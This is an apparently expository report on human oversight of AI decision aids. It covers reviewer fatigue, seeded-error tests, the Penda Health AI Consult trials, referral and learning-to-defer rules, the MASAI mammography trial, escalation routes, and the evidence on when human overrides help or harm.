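People can also stop checking because the work is dull or seems pointless. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline grades, or choose answers that were easy and pleasant to mark. Unlike the other two strategies, choosing easy and pleasant answers has no obvious connection with where the errors are, so an interface that overseers enjoy doesn't necessarily help them catch mistakes.

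The experts wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Their prototypes led to a framework of twelve design considerations.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried such ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from students and fellow tutors, and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything.

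Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface for the last weeks of the study. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted their impact, with good reason, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between overseers' interventions and the system's behaviour. The study included eight tutors and provides better evidence about how the work felt than about how many errors they caught.

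Mitchell and colleagues draw on such research to list six groups of measures. They write about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, but most of the measures also suit decision support.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Committing to a view first, choosing when to see the advice, answering questions about one's reasoning |
| Decision design | Reserving human approval for decisions that need judgement, reviewing related actions together |
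| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, planting errors, auditing past decisions |
| Training and exercises | Practising without AI, learning to recognise one's own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts |
| Role design | Choosing competent overseers who gain nothing from approval, removing throughput targets |

One recommendation is to combine measures, because some fail under the same conditions that cause the overseer to fail. A tired reviewer can unthinkingly click through a prompt meant to force reflection, whereas a scheduled break or an audit doesn't depend on that reviewer's judgement at the time.

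### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Logs can show that a reviewer is getting faster or disagreeing with the AI less often, but agreement rates are a poor guide to the quality of decisions. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a good deal between studies.

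A more direct test is to plant known errors among the system's outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

Suppose the benefits agency plants 20 wrong flags and a reviewer catches 8. The observed catch rate is 40%, but the reviewer may have been lucky or unlucky with these particular cases. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of

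(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.4, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the reviewer may be catching little more than one error in five or more than half of them. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 has an interval from about 39% to 78%. The two intervals overlap so much that the agency can't conclude the colleague is better.

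If the reviewer caught 80 of 200, the interval would shrink to between 33% and 47%. If one flag in 20 were a planted error, the reviewer would see 10 planted errors a shift, so a test with 20 would take two shifts and a test with 200 would take 20 shifts. Planting more errors per shift would be quicker, but it could make the reviewer more alert than usual and overstate the catch rate. The agency could instead pool the results of ten reviewers with 20 planted errors each, which would give a much better estimate of the team's catch rate but not of any one reviewer's.

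The agency must also count how many correct flags the reviewer cancels, because a reviewer who cancels every flag catches all 20 planted errors. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone must remove any that the reviewer misses before a claimant receives a demand for money.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that testing reviewers with planted errors is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results for performance reviews. Reviewers whose pay depended on their catch rate would have good reason to learn what planted errors look like. A test with 20 errors is also too imprecise for appraising individuals.

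### AI Consult: an AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the usual order so that the clinician decides and the AI checks. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, AI Consult. Whenever the clinician completes a key field in the electronic record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three signals:

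- *Green* is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- *Yellow* is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- *Red* is a pop-up about a safety problem, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but need not obey.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

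An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. It also added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting in case an alert was on its way.

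In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The tool also ran out of sight for the other clinicians, so the researchers could compare its final signal with the physicians' ratings in both groups.

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with the tool | Error rate after final red | After final yellow | After final green |
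|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 10% | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 13% | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The reductions are relative and imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Even after a green signal, physicians found treatment errors in a third of visits, so a clinician who assumes green means no errors may make omission errors. Reversing the order reduces the risk of copying the AI, but doesn't remove automation bias.

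In the tool's first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians ignored many red alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed champions in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

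Some of the improvement may be better note-taking, because the physicians rated records of the visits. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later trial that measured patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest. Experts again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as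 better with the tool.

The clinicians' main problem was ignoring good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues measured a median visit of 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the checks took very little time.

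### Which measures to choose

| Measure | What the evidence supports | Price in time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Less overreliance where checking is easier than doing the task | Seconds per case |
| Displayed confidence | Little protection by itself, but useful for choosing what to check if well calibrated | Seconds per case |
| Cognitive forcing | Fewer errors among laypeople on tasks they can check, especially those who like effortful thinking | From 30 seconds to a full unaided assessment |
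| Reflection machines | Indirect support from physicians diagnosing written cases | Time to answer each question |
| Training | Not enough by itself, even for physicians | 20 hours per physician in Pakistan |
| Workload limits | Necessary where people can't read the evidence in time, but no direct trial | Fewer cases per shift |
| AI as a second check | Better decisions and records among clinical officers, especially with coaching; no proven benefit to patients | Almost none where clinicians see every patient anyway |

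Having the person judge each case before seeing the software's output adds little work at Penda, because a clinical officer would examine every patient with or without the software. At the benefits agency, it would mean reviewing every claim by hand, which is the work the software was meant to save. The agency would do better to give reviewers the claimant's record and enough time to read it, and to have the software point to the entry behind each flag. It could then seed errors to test whether the team catches more of them than before.

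## Escalation: deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewers can spend longer on each case if fewer cases reach them. A benefits reviewer who reads the full record gets through 40 cases in a shift instead of 200, so unless the agency hires more people, it needs a way to choose which 40. Software can escalate cases that it can't settle reliably, and staff can escalate difficult cases or worries about the software to someone more senior. The mathematical theory behind escalation by software goes back to the 1950s, while escalation by staff depends more on how an organisation treats people who speak up.

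### The referral rule

Suppose the triage aid gives each patient a well-calibrated probability *p* of being in danger, and that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 20, and a nurse's review 0.4. The loss for a review covers the nurse's time and likely mistakes.

If the aid gives an all-clear, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 20*p*. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is 1 − *p*. Left to itself, the aid should choose whichever is smaller, which means an alarm for any patient above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should refer the patient when even the better of the two costs more than a review:

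min(20*p*, 1 − *p*) > 0.4.

Both quantities must exceed 0.4. The first does when *p* is above 2%, and the second when *p* is below 60%, so patients with *p* between 2% and 60% go to the nurse.

| Probability of danger | Expected loss of all-clear | Expected loss of alarm | Cheapest choice (review costs 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | All-clear |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | Review |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | Review |
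| 80% | 16.00 | 0.20 | Alarm |

The range is lopsided because a miss carries a much larger loss than a false alarm. At 60% the aid may raise the alarm by itself, even though four in ten of those alarms will be false. The expected loss of the best decision without a review is never above 0.95, so if a review added more loss than that, the aid should never refer a case.

A fixed cost of 0.4 is a simplification, because the expected cost of the nurse's mistakes depends on *p*. Suppose the nurse's time costs 0.3, and the nurse misses 10% of patients in danger and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. A review then costs 0.3 + 2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 1.9*p*. The lower limit hardly changes, from 2% to 2.2%, but the upper limit falls from 60% to about 21%. For a patient at 40%, the chance of the nurse missing the danger alone has an expected cost of 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 for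 raising the alarm without a review. A hospital that doesn't know how often its nurses are wrong could easily refer too many patients.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the version of this rule in which all errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a referral, the software should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the software answers yes above 80%, answers no below 20% and refers everything in between. It also points out that the software only has to place each case on the correct side of the limit, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. With *c* = 0.4, Chow's rule would refer triage patients whose chance of being in danger is between 40% and 60%, and would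 give an all-clear to someone with a 35% chance.

People often find it hard to put a cost on a missed patient. Selective prediction avoids this by ranking cases by confidence and letting the organisation choose how many the software decides. The share that it decides is its *coverage*. Lower coverage should mean a lower error rate on the cases that remain, as in this hypothetical ranking of the 1,000 triage patients:

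| Patients referred | Coverage | Aid's remaining errors | Error rate on cases it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 65 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 400 | 60% | 20 | 3.3% |

The first 100 referrals remove 35 of the aid's errors, but the last 200 remove only 20. If the nurse gets more than 10% of those last 200 patients wrong, referring them increases total errors. The curve doesn't show this because it leaves out what happens to a case after referral.

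### Learning to defer

Learning to defer adds the missing half by also modelling where the human is strong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the rule, the software should defer on a case *x* when

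P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier is right | *x*).

Suppose the aid is right for 85% of patients with chest pain and 70% of confused elderly patients, while the nurse is right for 95% and 65%. Chow's rule would refer the confused patients first, because the aid is less sure about them. Learning to defer would refer the patients with chest pain and leave the confused patients to the aid. That rule as written doesn't account for the nurse's time, so a hospital would have to add a penalty for using it.

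Developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training aims to minimise errors in the final decisions, whether the software or the expert makes them. Standard training methods can't handle an error count because it jumps from 0 to 1, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth function that has the same best solution. This function treats "defer" as one more possible answer, and rewards the software for choosing it only on cases that the expert got right.

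### CoDoC: deferral tested on old scans

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to commercial diagnostic software, which hospitals usually can't retrain. Its system, CoDoC, uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score, based on past cases with a known outcome and a recorded clinical decision. Where the clinicians do better, it defers those cases to them, and they read the images without AI.

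The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred some cases to the same process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop the system, puts the reduction in false positives at 25%, although the preprint's specificity figures imply about 21%.

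The fall in readings implies that nobody would have looked at roughly two thirds of the mammograms. The researchers also reused decisions that radiologists had made while reading every woman's images. The radiologists' accuracy might have been different if they had read only the deferred ones.

The tuberculosis results show more about when deferral can work. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh. It improved specificity for three of them but made no real difference for the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. Even when the researchers let the deferral rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases, which should have given it an unfair advantage, it gained very little. No threshold on the confidence score will help if the score doesn't pick out cases where the person would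 do better.

A later system for grading liver scarring had more to gain from dividing cases between radiologists and the model, because the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system needed radiologists for 73.7% to 92.0% fewer assessments.

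### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, tested a more cautious kind of referral on real patients. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and an AI risk score determined whether a second radiologist also read it.

The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Examinations that the software failed to process went to two readers as usual. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and reports the readings, detected cancers and false positives below. The other results come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

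| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The researchers also wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. They narrowly did so, because the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 with AI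 and 93 without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that screening found. It rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early will probably spare some women harsher treatment later, but other extra cancers may never have caused harm.

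It is also unclear how much of the gain came from referral. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores and, at the end of each reading, the software's marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to create a "beneficial bias" that would make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. (Readers still recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, despite instructions to recall all but obvious false positives.) The scores and marks may well explain the extra cancers detected, even though the rule for second readings explains the saved work.

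Detection may also have improved with practice. Sánchez reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started introducing it.

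### How referral fails

No referral rule catches errors that the software makes with confidence. If the triage aid gives a patient in danger a probability of 1%, the patient gets an all-clear and no nurse reviews the case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that only 45% of interval cancers received the top score from the version of Transpara that MASAI used. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% would have had a single reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

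Such errors can also prevent their own detection. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies software that estimates its own accuracy from the cases it refers, since those are the only ones an expert checks. If a few early checks happen to go well, the estimate becomes too high. The software then stops referring that type of case and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm guards against this by assuming the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence, so it keeps referring cases until enough have been checked.

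A hospital can also have a nurse check a random sample of the all-clears. If the nurse checks 150 and finds nobody in danger, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all-clears are wrong. At ten minutes each, the 150 checks take 25 hours.

Calibration can drift as well. If a new illness spreads, for example, the patients whom the aid puts at 1% may come to have a real risk of 3%. The expected loss of an all-clear is then 0.6, so they should see a nurse, but the aid still calculates 0.2 and clears them. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly, which they rarely are. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes Chow's rule as inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does badly when the estimates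 are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class.

A software update can change what a score means. In the Norwegian study, the older version of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. This was an improvement, but a clinic that had chosen its threshold using the older version would need to recheck that threshold.

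Staff may also have too little time to review every referral. If 300 of the 1,000 triage patients fall between 2% and 60%, reviewing them takes 50 hours. If the nurses have less time than that, patients have to wait, and each referral delays everyone behind it. Saketos and colleagues include this delay in the cost of a referral, so the software refers fewer patients as the queue grows. If the delay doubled the cost of a review to 0.8, the range would shrink to between 4% and 20%. Patients between 2% and 4% would then get an all-clear without a review, and those between 20% and 60% would get an alarm.

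In experiments with language models answering mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could keep up, but made a considerable difference when they couldn't. The method assumes that experts are always right, and when the queue is full, the software has to answer however low its confidence. A patient with a 3% risk therefore sees a nurse on a quiet night but not on a busy one. This may be the best use of the nurses' time, but the hospital should make that decision in advance.

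Finally, referral changes which cases the reviewer sees, so their overall accuracy may not hold for the referred cases. Suppose a nurse correctly assesses 95% of 800 easy patients and 70% of 200 hard ones, or 90% overall. If the aid refers only the hard ones, a hospital that relies on the 90% figure will expect 20 errors, but the nurse will make 60.

Reviewing hard cases all day also tires people. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, they would wrongly flag about 17 of every 100 healthy women early on and 28 later. A rule that uses a radiologist's average performance therefore refers too many cases to them late in the morning.

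Mou and colleagues' method adjusts referrals according to whether the expert's recent decisions were right. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead count the cases the person has already had and set upper and lower limits on the workload. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. Both methods beat ordinary learning to defer, but only with simulated experts. Tracking recent performance would be difficult in breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to come to light. Counting cases is much easier, and a hospital can do it without machine learning.

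### Language models that decide when to ask

A language model often both produces an answer and decides whether to ask a person about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on four datasets of recorded outcomes and human decisions, including loan approvals and comments that people had labelled as toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. In most conditions, the prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, so the researchers could see how the models responded to a known level of risk.

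All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed widely in how much risk they accepted. GPT-5-mini's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. On the fitted line, two others would have escalated more than half their cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The models overrated themselves in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

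The right threshold for escalation depends on how much worse a wrong action is than an escalation. If it is four times as bad, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points will in effect use a threshold of 65%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% when the prompt stated this ratio and the model could reason at greater length. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, stating the ratio barely helped unless the model could also reason at length, and the two together raised its score from 62.0% to 78.8%.

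DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the Qwen model to write out the expected-cost calculation, after which it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task left out of its training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model used a made-up figure, and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught the model the arithmetic, which is the easy part. A hospital would still have to measure how accurate the model is on that hospital's patients. All eight models are now old, so their specific thresholds matter less than the finding that each model needs testing before anyone relies on it to escalate cases.

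Some systems escalate to another model instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a small language model should keep estimating its chance of success while it works, and hand over to a larger one if the estimate falls too low. This may well reduce errors with little extra computation, but no person makes the final decision.

### When staff need to escalate

A nurse needs someone to call when a patient looks worse than the aid's all-clear suggests. A benefits reviewer does too, on noticing that the software keeps flagging people with two part-time jobs.

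Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, have built part of such a route into software that drafts medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. If a draft is too hard to read, contradicts the prescribed dose or leaves out a safety warning, the software can't release it until a reviewer resolves the problem. A log records what triggered the review, which passage is affected and which role has to resolve it. Supervisors adjust the thresholds based on how often drafts are escalated and which corrections recur. The paper describes a working design but reports no user study. The design also sets no deadline for the reviewer and no rule for what happens if nobody responds, both of which would matter on a night shift.

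An escalation route needs a named recipient. "Tell your manager" is too vague on a night shift, so the rota should show which doctor takes calls about patients and who takes reports about the aid. These should usually be different people, because the doctor must be able to change the decision about one patient, while the person who collects reports must be able to change the aid's threshold or stop its use. Reports need to reach one place because individual nurses can't see the pattern. If the aid's misses rise from 10 to 30 per 1,000 patients and ten nurses share the work, each nurse sees at most three instead of one and may well attribute the increase to chance.

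The recipient also needs a time limit shorter than the time the harm takes to happen. The limit may be five minutes for a breathless patient and two weeks for a disputed debt. If the recipient hasn't responded by then, the case should go to a second person, preferably one who is unlikely to be busy with the same emergency.

If nobody answers, a default has to apply, and the losses in the referral rule can help to choose it. For a patient with a 10% chance of being in danger, an all-clear has an expected loss of 2 and an alarm 0.9, so the nurse should treat the patient as an emergency. At the benefits agency, the sensible default is to send no demand for repayment until someone has reviewed the flag, because the agency can recover the money later. A planner who can't get an answer about a doubtful target should not strike it. Many systems instead let the software's output stand unless somebody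 changes it, so more decisions go unreviewed as staff become more overloaded.

People also need protection when they raise a concern. Suppose a nurse must choose between calling a doctor and letting an all-clear stand. If making the call has a weight of 0.4, the nurse should call whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If the nurse also expects a reprimand for wasting the doctor's time, and that weighs as much as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 7%. Managers in the Polish employment offices had a similar effect when they discouraged advisers from changing the algorithm's categories. An organisation can promise not to count unfounded concerns against anyone, but the people who receive the concerns have to understand why most will be unfounded. At a threshold of 2%, 49 out of 50 calls about borderline patients will concern someone who is fine. If a doctor treats those 49 calls as mistakes,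 nurses will soon learn not to call about borderline patients, including those in danger.

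## Override: when departing from the system helps and when it harms

A nurse who doubts an all-clear can also override it without calling anyone, by treating the patient as an emergency. Sending a patient who set off an alarm back to the waiting room is an override too.

An organisation can easily grant the formal right to override, but to use it, people need time to look at the case, information to judge it by, and a workplace that doesn't penalise them for disagreeing. The benefits reviewer with two minutes per case and no record lacks the time and information, and some Polish employment offices penalised advisers who disagreed.

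Someone who has all three can still make matters worse, because people overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a system makes *E* errors in *N* yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer looks at all of them. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct outputs. The number of errors left is

*E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*w*.

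The first term counts the system's errors that the reviewer let through, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer added. Review reduces the total only if *cE* is greater than *w*(*N* − *E*), which is the same as

*c*/*w* > (*N* − *E*)/*E*.

The triage aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, so it has nine correct outputs for every wrong one. Overrides therefore reduce total errors only if the nurse is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If the nurse corrects 50% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct outputs, the ratio is ten, just above that threshold. The nurse removes 50 errors and adds 45, which lowers the total from 100 to 95.

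Suppose the supplier improves the aid until it makes only 20 errors, and the nurse works as before. The nurse removes 10 errors and adds 49, so errors rise from 20 to 59. To break even, the nurse would have to overturn only about 1% of the correct outputs instead of 5%.

The break-even error rate for the system is *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 9.1% for this nurse. Below that rate, the hospital would make fewer errors by following the aid every time. But *c* and *w* would probably change with the aid. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder to spot, and a nurse who trusts the new version more may overturn fewer of its outputs, both right and wrong. A hospital therefore needs to measure *c* and *w* again after each upgrade.

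If the hospital can find out which overrides were right, it can use a simpler test. When all errors count equally, overriding reduces the total if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. The nurse's overrides met this test with the original aid, when 50 of 95 were right, but not with the improved one, when only 10 of 59 were.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

In triage, a miss counts for more than a false alarm. The referral rule earlier used a loss of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the original aid's 10 misses and 90 false alarms give a total loss of 290. The table compares the nurse above with two others. One reviews only the alarms and cancels 60 of the 90 false ones, but also 9 of the 90 correct ones. The other reviews only the all-clears and finds 5 of the 10 missed patients, but also raises an alarm for 81 of the 810 patients who are fine.

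| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 10 | 90 | 100 | 290 |
| Nurse who reviews everything | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 | 276 |
| Nurse who reviews only alarms | 19 | 30 | 49 | 410 |
| Nurse who reviews only all-clears | 5 | 171 | 176 | 271 |

The nurse who cancels alarms halves the number of errors but does the most harm, so a hospital that judged its staff by accuracy would reward the more harmful nurse. With these losses, cancelling alarms reduces the loss only if the nurse cancels more than 20 false alarms for each correct one, and this nurse cancels fewer than seven. The nurse who questions all-clears greatly increases the number of errors but slightly reduces the loss.

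The result also depends on treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only five times as bad, the loss would be 140 for the aid alone, 125 for the nurse who cancels alarms, and 196 for the nurse who questions all-clears. Whether an override policy helps can therefore depend on a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made it possible to test whether people catch a system's errors. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's actual history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017.

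At the time, the highest scores for risk of removal came with a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners overrode the label and chose not to investigate in 34% of all cases that had it, and in 43% of the cases that had it wrongly because of the fault, a real but modest difference.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' later decisions support the screeners' choices. After visits, the agency accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

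De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners still had the phone call and the original records, where the family's history was correct. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with a score may not do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of operators.

The study provides better evidence about *c* than about *w*. Its benchmark is the corrected score, which is only a prediction. A screener who dismissed a family with a correct score of 19 may have been right to do so, so the study can't count wrong overrides. Many of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. But the study covers trained staff making real decisions, which is rare in this field, and nobody could ethically have run it as an experiment.

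### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges' overrides of an algorithm with what happened next. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

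A judge might override because the algorithm has misjudged a defendant, or because the judge wants to release more people in general than the designers did. The second reason is a disagreement about the threshold and is not evidence about the judge's skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

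Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though the standard error is 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. This suggests that the judges were detaining many of the wrong people, although the gap is small compared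 with the uncertainty.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. Experience and political affiliation didn't predict which judges were in this group, but former police officers were less likely to be. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

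The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

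Misconduct is a reasonable measure of these decisions because the law in this city allowed judges to consider nothing else at this stage. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness.

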